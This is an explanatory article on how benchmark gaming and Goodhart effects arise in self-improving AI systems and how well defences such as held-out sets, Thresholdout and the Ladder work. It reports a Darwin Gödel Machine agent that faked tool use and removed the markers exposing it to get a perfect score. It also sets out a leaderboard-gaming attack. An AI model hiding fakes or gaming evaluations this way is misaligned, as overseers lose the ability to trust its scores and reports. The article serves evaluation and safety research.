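# Proxy failure in self-improving AI systems: how benchmark gaming arises and how well the defences work

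## The improvement loop and what it optimises

A self-improving AI system proposes changes to its own prompts, code or weights (the numbers in a model that training sets) and keeps the changes that score better. The score is something easy to measure, such as the share of programming exercises the system solves. The designers' intended goal is usually too difficult or too vague to measure directly. For example, a company that sells a coding assistant wants software that works and that its customers' engineers can still maintain two years later, but it can't wait two years to score each change. So the system optimises a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the intended goal. Proxy failure occurs when the proxy keeps rising while progress toward the intended goal stalls or reverses.

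Economists and social scientists described the same pattern of proxy failure in monetary targets and school tests in the 1970s. A self-improving system differs from these cases mainly in that it repeats the cycle of measuring and adjusting more often, and a person needs to watch less of it.

### One turn of the loop

Take a coding assistant that consists of a fixed language model and a page of written instructions, and suppose it may rewrite the instructions but not the model. Its developers give it 300 bugs from various software projects, each with automated tests that pass only when the bug is gone. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

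The assistant first attempts some of the bugs with its current instructions, and a set of tests marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The tests serve as the evaluator, which is whatever turns an attempt into a score. An evaluator could also be an answer key, a human, or another model acting as judge. The assistant then reads the records of its failures and proposes a change to its instructions. For example, if it often declared a bug fixed without running the project's own tests, it might add a line telling itself to run them. It attempts the bugs again with the new instructions, and a control program compares the two scores. The program keeps the new instructions if the score went up and discards them otherwise. The cycle then repeats with whichever version was kept.

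The intended goal influences these steps only through the tasks and the evaluator, which somebody chooses at the start.

Developers who want to know whether a gain is real divide the 300 bugs into three sets of 100 before the loop begins. Scores and records from the search set guide the proposed changes. The control program uses the validation set to choose among candidate instructions, but the assistant never reads that set's records, so it cannot write changes to suit those bugs. Developers use the held-out set only for the final measurement.

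Suppose six bugs in the search set come from one project that stores dates in an odd format, and the assistant adds a line about that format. Its search score rises by six points, but its validation score stays the same because no other project stores dates that way. This is overfitting, a gain that depends on peculiarities of the tasks and disappears on other tasks with the same aim. The line about running the tests raises both scores, so the program keeps it. After forty candidates, the winning instructions might solve 58 of the search bugs, 54 of the validation bugs and 50 of the held-out ones. The figure to report is 50, because the program picked the winner partly for its luck on the validation bugs.

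### Weights, harnesses and whole codebases

In the example, only a page of text changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates two pathways for self-improvement. In the first, the system updates the model's weights, using examples it has generated, its own judgements of its work, or experience gathered by acting in an environment. In the second, the weights stay fixed and the system changes its "scaffolding", meaning its prompts, memory, tools or all of these. Many engineers call the scaffolding a harness, which includes everything around a fixed model that shapes how it works, including the control code. Harness evolution is the automatic search for a better harness, guided by scores on tasks.

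Changes to a system's instructions are easier for people to check than changes to its weights. A person can read a new line in an instruction file, guess what it is for, and delete it. A weight update alters many numbers at once, and the practical way to find out what it did is to run more tests, so the check depends on how good those tests are.

Some systems go beyond editing prompts and let an agent (a model that acts over many steps using tools) edit its whole codebase, including the code it uses for editing. Others combine the pathways. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that evolves its harness first. When the gains level off, it trains the weights, whereas the systems the paper compares it with would keep changing the harness or stop. The score guides both stages, so a flaw in the score can end up in the weights as well as the code.

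### From proofs to test scores

The idea of a program that rewrites itself for the better once had a much stricter form. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a hypothetical program that may change any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change helps. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function u. A typical u is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

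u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's current state, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward at the current time step t, and T is the machine's last time step. E is the expected value, given what the designers know about the environment.

The searcher tries pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs until it finds a valid proof that running the rewrite now gives a higher u than leaving the code alone. The machine then runs the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone includes continuing the search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls such a change globally optimal, relative to the machine's resources and its initial way of searching for proofs.

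The machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Schmidhuber concedes that some true statements have no proof in a given formal system, and that a machine with limited time and memory will miss many proofs that do exist. The proof also concerns only u. If the rewards stand in for a goal the designers could not write down, the machine gets provably better at collecting the rewards, but the theorem does not guarantee any progress towards that goal.

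Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement for proof in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They argue that most changes to an AI system are impossible to prove beneficial in practice, even changes that look obviously good. For example, a tool for running tests may help an agent in one set-up and confuse it in another. Their system instead tries each change on a coding benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, and judges the change by its score.

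The search begins with a single coding agent, a frozen language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each run has 80 iterations, and each iteration produces one new agent. A control program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a feature it lacks, and then receives that proposal as a programming task on its own code. To save money, the control program tests the new agent in stages. It first gets ten tasks that check whether it can still edit code, and if it passes, it gets 50 more. In the experiments on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, an agent that solved over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive was tested on another 140.

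Unlike the simple keep-or-discard rule, the archive keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores worse than its parent. Scores affect which agent the control program draws as the next parent. An agent's odds rise with its score, fall with the number of working offspring it already has, and never reach zero. Zhang and colleagues wanted weak agents to survive as stepping stones, and in the SWE-bench run some did. In the best agent's lineage, scores fell below the parent's at iterations 4 and 56 before rising above those of all earlier agents. Results were worse when the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent. When they kept the archive but had the original agent write all the changes, the gains came early and then tapered off.

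Over the 80 iterations, the SWE-bench score climbed from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the original agent scored 14.2% and the best evolved one 30.7%. Two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, did the benchmark tasks, so these scores don't indicate what coding agents score today. Zhang and colleagues got 59.5% on SWE-bench tasks by running the evolved agent on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no further evolution.

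The SWE-bench result comes from tasks that guided the search, whereas the Polyglot rise to 30.7% is for the full benchmark, which includes the 50 tasks used in the search. On those 50 tasks alone, Zhang and colleagues report a rise from 14.0% to 38.0%. The original agent did about equally well on the 50 tasks and the full Polyglot benchmark, so the search tasks were no easier for it. The gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark, and probably smaller still on the tasks outside the search. Each of the 50 tasks moves the score by two points, so the exact size of the gap deserves little weight.

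A better test of generality is to evolve an agent on one benchmark and run it on the other, whose tasks played no part in its search. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2%. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, where the original agent scored 20.0%. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence of general skill rather than overfitting. That seems right for the Polyglot result, but the SWE-bench result seems weaker evidence, because the gain was only 4.5 points, compared with 30 for the agent evolved on SWE-bench itself.

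All of this rests on what Zhang and colleagues call a key assumption, that a higher benchmark score means better coding and better coding means better self-modification. The score helps decide which agent writes the next one, so a mistake in the score can carry over into later generations. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety or robustness, the loop could amplify the misalignment from one generation to the next. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. In a side experiment, an agent was scored on not faking its tool use, and it got a perfect score by removing the markers that would have exposed the fakes.

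### Where the score comes from

Benchmark scores are one of three data-driven objectives that a loop can optimise. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and two versions of a system can be compared on exactly the same tasks. But they cover only what the test writers thought of. For the coding assistant, a benchmark can show that the tests pass without showing whether anyone can read the code. Scores can also be distorted by contamination, where the model's training data included the test tasks or their answers, so a high score may reflect memory. Zhang and colleagues thought contamination was likely for SWE-bench, and chose Polyglot partly because it is less popular.

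Learned evaluators can cover some of what tests miss. They are models trained on human judgements, or prompted with criteria, to grade other models' work. Such a judge can give the assistant marks for readable code. However, its marks are predictions, and a loop that tries enough variations may find code that the judge overrates. Systems officially scored by tests can also use learned evaluators internally. One improvement the Darwin Gödel Machine found was to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best.

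Harvested metrics come from users' behaviour, such as ratings, clicks, or the share of the assistant's suggestions that programmers accept. Of the three kinds of metric, they are the closest to real use, and developers can collect them in large quantities at almost no cost. But a programmer in a hurry may accept a suggestion because it looks right, and a bug in it may surface a month later, when no one connects it with the decision to accept.

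### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the standard name for what can go wrong with any such number. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces it to a paper on British monetary management that he gave at its Sydney conference in July 1975 and published the following year. In the wording that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

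The regularities in question linked the money supply to incomes and so to inflation. According to Goodhart's own account, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), central banks in the early 1970s each targeted the measure of money that had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Some of that could be chance, since the relationship that looks steadiest of several will on average look less steady afterwards, even if nobody targets it. Goodhart writes that he based the law on limited observation, without deeper analysis, and he later called it "a throwaway line in a speech" in an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*.

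The popular version of Goodhart's law is more absolute than Goodhart's own, which described a tendency. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities, gave the wording that most people now quote, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (p. 308, according to FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*). Goodhart's more cautious version is a better guide for self-improving systems, because a proxy can lose part of its value and still be worth using, and how much it loses has to be determined by experiment.

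Campbell's law may be older. The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated it in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he had presented at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to track. One of his examples was a school experiment in Texarkana that paid outside contractors based on how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. When an outside evaluator found out, the contractors replied that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that test.

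Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, a definition that fits software as well as schools. They add that the effect becomes more important as more optimisation is aimed at the proxy. Somebody had to decide to cheat in Texarkana, but a self-improvement loop can produce the effect without such a decision, because its control program favours whatever scores well, regardless of why.

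## Why selecting on an imperfect measure loses the goal

If the developers of the coding assistant could score every candidate on millions of bugs instead of 100, no candidate could win by getting lucky on a few. Some would still score better than they deserve, because the tests don't check whether engineers can maintain the code.

Below, "error" means this lasting difference between a candidate's score and its value for the intended goal. The harm it does depends mainly on how large the rare errors get and whether the error is linked to the goal.

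### Four types of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways optimisation can make a proxy diverge from its goal. The definitions below follow the summary in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), and each has an example from a system that optimises a score.

- Regressional: the score is the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest score also tends to choose a large error. A loop that tries 100 instruction pages will probably keep one that the tests overrate.
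- Extremal: the proxy follows the goal over the usual range and stops following it at the extremes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of a learned judge that has only seen cases where longer answers were better, so a system trained on its marks keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal usually occur together, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a case, reported by Wahi, in which a prompt change raised a score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary, while the system became no more precise at identifying defects.
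- Adversarial: an agent works to raise the proxy without serving the goal. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the markers of its faked tool use comes close, although it need not have intended to deceive anyone.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests the regressional type is the easiest to counter, because anyone who knows roughly how noisy a score is can discount the score accordingly. The extremal type is harder to anticipate, because the proxy may look reliable in every case checked so far.

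### Normally distributed error

The regressional type is simple enough to work out exactly. Let G be a candidate's value for the goal, X the error, and M = G + X the score. Suppose G and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has variance 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.

The best of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average. The best score among 100 candidates is therefore about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. To find how much of that is real, note that G and X have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way. If all we know is the sum, each accounts for half of it on average:

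E[ G | M = m ] = m/2

The winner's expected goal value is therefore about 1.77, which is half the apparent gain. The other half is error. Gao and colleagues show that when the variances of the goal value G and the error X differ, the real share of the gain is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)). If an evaluator's error variance is a quarter of the goal's variance, four fifths of the gain is real.

This failure is milder than it sounds. Developers who could select on the goal directly would get a goal value of 2.51, so selecting on the proxy still achieves about 71% of what was available. With 10,000 candidates, the winning score rises to about 5.45 and its goal value to about 2.72, and the goal value never falls as candidates are added. The developers will report twice the true gain, but they have picked the right candidate given what they know. Halving every score would correct the report without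 changing the ranking.

Scores become less reliable for telling the best candidates apart. The correlation between score and goal is 0.71 across all candidates but only about 0.30 within the top 1% of scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal error this correlation goes to zero as selection tightens, though extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls the effect "benign" when the goal keeps rising anyway.

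### Rare but very large errors

A normal distribution makes huge errors almost impossible, but real evaluators may make them more often. Suppose an evaluator scores 999 candidates in 1,000 exactly right, but a fault adds a bonus to the score of the remaining one. The bonuses vary in size, and both the bonuses and the differences between them are much larger than any difference between candidates on the goal. The fault affects good and bad candidates equally often. The table compares this evaluator with the one in the previous example.

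| Candidates tried | Winner's expected goal value, normal error | Winner's expected goal value, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | about 0 |

With 100 candidates, the faulty evaluator is the better of the two, because there is a 90% chance that no candidate triggers the fault, in which case it picks the best one. With 10,000 candidates, about ten trigger the fault. The one with the largest bonus wins, and on average it is no better than a candidate picked at random. Developers who compared the two evaluators in a small search would therefore choose the wrong one for a large search.

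The general version of this result concerns heavy-tailed errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. One example is a power law, where doubling x always divides the chance by about the same number. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider developers who accept only candidates above some score and keep raising the bar. They prove that the expected goal value of the accepted candidates returns to the average of all candidates under these conditions:

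- the error is independent of the goal;
- the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, so that when two errors add up to something enormous, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it;
- the goal has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error.

The reasoning is the same as in the table. An extreme score requires an extreme contribution from either the goal or the error, and the error is far more likely to be the source.

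Whether further selection is useless or harmful depends on the shape of the error's tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through several cases in which the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. When the error is exponentially distributed, with a tail just too light to count as heavy, the goal rises with selection at first and then levels off. If an exponential error exceeds a threshold, the expected excess is the same whatever the threshold. Once the bar for selection is high enough, good and bad candidates therefore clear it by the same margin on average, and a higher score gives no further information about the goal. Further selection is then useless, which they call a weak Goodhart effect.

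With a power-law error the expected margin grows with the mark. If the error's density falls as x to the power −β, with β above 3, then for a high enough bar m a candidate of goal value g that clears the bar has an expected score of

m + (m − g)/(β − 2)

This decreases as g increases. A bad candidate needs a larger error to reach the bar, so it tends to overshoot by more. Among the accepted candidates, higher scores now go with lower goal values, and each time the bar is raised, the average goal value falls, until it returns to one half, its average without selection. This is El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong Goodhart effect, in which further selection gives a worse result than stopping earlier.

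The harm can begin even when selection is mild. For errors with a power-law tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough rule, selecting no more strictly than the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the correlation between score and goal across all candidates. A correlation of 0.99 would justify selecting the top 14%. Selecting the top 1%, about as strict as taking the best of 100, would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule is far from universal. When they also gave the goal a power-law tail, thinner than the error's, the harm in one computed case began only when selecting about one candidate in four million.

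If a measure's error is independent of the goal value, candidates selected for scoring above a threshold are no worse on average than a random pick, because a candidate with a higher goal value is at least as likely to pass as one with a lower value. Selection can do worse than chance only if the error depends on the goal value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value, but its tail gets thicker as the goal value falls. As the threshold rises, the expected goal value of the selected candidates falls without limit.

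El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommender system whose suggestions gradually change what its user wants. They ranked 100,000 versions of it using a measure that underestimated this influence but had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The top-ranked version scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. The simulation is deliberately crude, and they don't offer it as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that an overall correlation is a poor guide to how good the top-ranked candidate is.

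### Measured overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models from the GPT-3 series, which are now several generations old. Their proxies were reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements to trace a whole curve would have cost too much, so they replaced the humans with a larger reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true or "gold" reward. They labelled pairs of answers with this model, trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimised against the proxies.

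They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the system writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. In reinforcement learning, the system's weights change step by step so that highly rated answers become more likely. For both methods they measured how far the system had moved using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 3.6 for n = 100. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R relative to the starting system followed these formulas:

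Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes the loss that eventually outweighs it. Both constants differ between methods and between proxies. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. With both methods, the proxy's rating keeps rising throughout.

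Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. The gold reward peaked at nearly the same distance whether the system being optimised had 1.2 or 6 billion parameters, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Independent normal error can't explain these curves, because with such error the goal would rise forever. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal type, as the optimised answers drift away from those the proxy was trained on. Best-of-n searches close to the original system, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the last one's result. A self-improvement loop that builds each version on the previous winner resembles reinforcement learning in this respect, and can move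 much further from the cases on which people checked its evaluator.

The main weakness is that the gold reward is itself a neural network, so the curves show how one model's scores diverge from another's. The larger model had its own errors about what people want, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves those out.

Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) based the reward on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the proxy kept rising to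 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the height of the peak depends on M, here the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Their theory treats answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Since M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about the rest, the best one can hope for is roughly the best of 2M draws. The gain therefore can't exceed

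σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew in line with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slowness of the growth. If the square-root law held indefinitely, doubling the peak gain from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion.

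The same theory implies that the number of candidates worth choosing among grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Searching through more candidates than that mostly finds mistakes in the proxy. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual training of the system to future work, so the problem with the gold reward remains.

Retraining the proxy during optimisation helps up to a point. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model in each, should add β d ln k to the final gold reward, provided that α and β stay the same from round to round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated such rounds, again with a model as the gold standard, and found that overoptimisation shrank but the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

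### When the proxy and the goal keep rising together

Developers routinely optimise imperfect proxies and still get better systems. Reward models helped turn text predictors into useful assistants, and the evolved coding agents in the previous section improved on a benchmark that their search had not used.

Selecting harder on an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall, although the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this pattern is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. It also gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. That proxy still ranks the answers perfectly,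 so using it for best-of-n can't lower the expected true reward as n grows.

A proxy that ranks candidates correctly therefore still serves the goal, at least when the system is picking among finished candidates. A correct ranking is less of a guarantee when the score is used to train the model's weights. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-n selection but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning.

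Light-tailed errors are another favourable condition. Kwa and colleagues prove that the expected goal value rises without limit as selection tightens if the goal has no upper limit and the error is independent of the goal, with a tail that thins out faster than any exponential. It also helps if the goal has a heavier tail than the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that in this case, if both tails follow power laws, the correlation between score and goal approaches 1 among the top candidates. In a field where a few changes are enormous improvements and the evaluator's mistakes are modest, the highest scores mostly belong to real breakthroughs.

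Some dependence between error and goal is tolerable too. When both are normal, with variances a for the goal and b for the error and a covariance c between them, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the expected goal value above a high bar m is about

m (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

They prove this for cases where the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that the goal rises with the score. In other cases, the goal rises with the score if a + c is positive and falls if it is negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the goal falls by a quarter of a point for every point the score gains, even without a heavy tail. For the coding assistant, this could happen if most of the variation in scores came from shortcuts that help pass tests but make the code harder to maintain.

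*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) shows that an improvement loop can be expected to make progress if, roughly, the combined noise in generating and checking candidates is small enough. Chojecki advises strengthening the checker rather than the generator. Programs that learn Go by playing themselves fit the condition well because the rules determine who won. However, capability in the theorem is itself a score on a set of tests, so the theorem does not cover the gap between those tests and the intended goal.

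It is much less clear how often real evaluators meet these conditions. Kwa and colleagues had two open reward models rate random strings of text, and had one of them also rate replies from a chat model. Most of the distributions of ratings looked close to normal, and a deliberate search for highly rated strings found only small rewards. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, which might help explain why training on reward models has worked. But Kwa and colleagues tested only two fairly small models, and they think the other assumption, that the error is independent of the goal, is probably violated in practice.

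Maier, Maier and David (2025) are much more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that nobody can write down the true goal for a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can measure the tail of the error, and developers can't know in advance where further optimisation will start to do harm. A proxy for something as complicated as human preferences also leaves many things unmeasured, and the error can grow along any of them. They therefore consider the strong Goodhart effect a plausible default and call for a principled limit on optimisation.

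The point about prediction seems right. The claim about the default is weaker, because it extends results that they acknowledge are proven only for particular families of distributions, and the favourable cases above come from the same body of work. Developers who can't predict the turning point may also still notice it. Gao and colleagues could see theirs because they had a second measure that the optimisation did not use. Developers of a self-improving system can look for one in the same way, by occasionally running a slower and more trustworthy assessment of the current version, such as having engineers maintain its code for a few months.

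## How a test set wears out

A second measure is useful only while it stays independent of the search it is supposed to check. Held-out tasks can lose that independence if developers use them to choose between versions of a system so often that luck explains much of the best score, or if the tasks and their answers end up in the model's training data. Both can happen even if every task tests the right skill and the evaluator makes no mistakes.

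### Fifty equal candidates

Suppose fifty versions of the coding assistant would each solve 50% of all possible bugs, and developers test each version on 100 bugs. A version's score has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of fifty draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score should be about 61%. On fresh bugs, the version with that score will solve about 50%.

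| Test tasks | Standard deviation of one score | Expected best of 50 | Expected best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 55.6% | 58.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 53.6% | 55.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 51.1% | 51.6% |

Using four times as many tasks halves the false gain. Trying twenty times as many candidates increases it by less than half.

Repeated runs help too, but how much depends on where the noise comes from. Language models work with some randomness, so a version may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose every version has a 90% chance with the easier half of all bugs and a 10% chance with the harder half. For a single attempt at a single bug the variance is 0.25, of which 0.09 comes from the randomness of the attempt and 0.16 from whether the bug is easy or hard. With r attempts at each of n bugs, the variance of the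 score is

(0.16 + 0.09/r)/n

Making four attempts at each of 100 bugs, instead of one, reduces the standard deviation of the score from 5 points to 4.3. Using about the same compute to make one attempt at each of 400 different bugs reduces it to 2.5.

Repeated runs look more useful when the aim is to compare candidates. If the same bugs are easy for all fifty versions, a lucky draw of easy bugs raises every score equally. The scores then differ only because of randomness in the attempts, and the winner's expected false gain is 6.7 points instead of 11.2. Making four attempts per bug halves that to 3.4. Candidates in a self-improvement loop usually share a model and most of a harness, so they are probably closer to this case.

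### Questions that depend on earlier answers

The fifty versions existed before anyone saw a score. For k candidates fixed in advance and n tasks, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound:

P(some score is wrong by more than ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2ε²n)

The largest likely error among k candidates scored on n tasks therefore grows only as √(log k / n). With 10,000 tasks, there is a 95% chance that all fifty scores are within 2 percentage points of their true values. A million candidates would widen that margin to only 3 points.

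A self-improvement loop breaks the assumption behind this bound, because each new candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones. Blum and Hardt show how much damage this can do with an attack on a test made up of n yes-or-no questions with hidden answers:

1. Submit k complete sets of random answers and note their scores.
2. Keep the sets that got at least half the answers right.
3. For each question, submit the majority answer among the sets that remain.

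Each remaining set of answers agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With k submissions and n questions, the final score exceeds 50% by an amount of order √(k/n), even though the attacker knows nothing about the subject. On 100 questions, the best of 500 random submissions would score about 65%, while the majority vote would score nearly 90%.

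An honest analyst can make the same mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and split the records evenly into a training set and a holdout set. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. Because the analyst had already used the holdout set to choose the attributes, it was no longer a fair test of the classifier.

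### Two ways to limit what each answer reveals

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. In the coding example, the search set would serve as the training set and the validation set as the holdout. The operator chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution symmetric around zero.

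1. Add noise of scale 2σ to T.
2. When the analyst asks a question, such as what share of bugs a version solves, compute the answer on both sets.
3. Add fresh noise of scale 4σ to the threshold. If the two answers differ by no more than this, return the training answer. The analyst learns only that the sets roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, return the holdout answer plus noise of scale σ. Deduct one from the budget and draw new noise for T.
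5. Stop answering once the budget is used up.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, until the budget runs out, all of m questions get answers within τ of the truth with probability 1 − β, provided that the holdout set has a size of order

( ln(m/β) / τ² ) × min{ B, √( B ln( ln(m/β)/τ ) ) }

The required size of the test set grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. It grows faster with the number of questions for which the training data gives a badly wrong answer. The proof uses differential privacy, which guarantees that no single record can change the answers much. This stops the analyst from tailoring candidates to individual records.

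The constants in the proof are so large that 1,000 questions, with a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of ten, would require about 70 million holdout tasks. Dwork and colleagues say they don't intend these values for direct use, and they chose less strict settings for their own experiment. With 10,000 holdout records, Thresholdout still prevented the overfitting. When they linked 20 attributes to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

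Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and was designed for competition leaderboards. It needs only a margin η:

1. Compute the error rate of each new submission on the hidden answers.
2. If it is lower than the best published error rate by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. It becomes the new best.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Most random submissions now return a score the attacker already had. After k submissions on a test set of n examples, the published best score has an error of at most order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), with high probability. No method can guarantee an error smaller than order √(log k / n). The Ladder guarantees accuracy only for the best score, not for submissions that fail to beat it, which lets it avoid a known limit. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² questions that depend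 on earlier answers.

This guarantee is also loose at realistic sizes. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 tasks, it places the best published score within about 16 points of the true value with 95% confidence, even with a well-chosen margin.

Blum and Hardt's practical version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically at s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between the new submission and the previous best. When they attacked a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, the ordinary scoring method became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. They also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real submissions to a machine-learning contest on Kaggle, and the rankings hardly changed. There had been little overfitting in that contest, so this result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm.

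The Ladder is weaker against someone with several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of tasks needed to keep the error within ε grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts. A self-improving system that runs several branches and pools their scores has much the same advantage.

### ImageNet and Kaggle

If these worst cases were typical, the most popular benchmarks of the 2010s should have been useless by the end of the decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked two of them, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which are collections of labelled images that researchers had used to test models for almost ten years. They built new test sets from the same image sources, following the original labelling instructions as closely as they could.

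Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Random sampling could explain only a point or two of the drop. The rest had to come from overfitting to the old test sets or from some difference between the old and new images.

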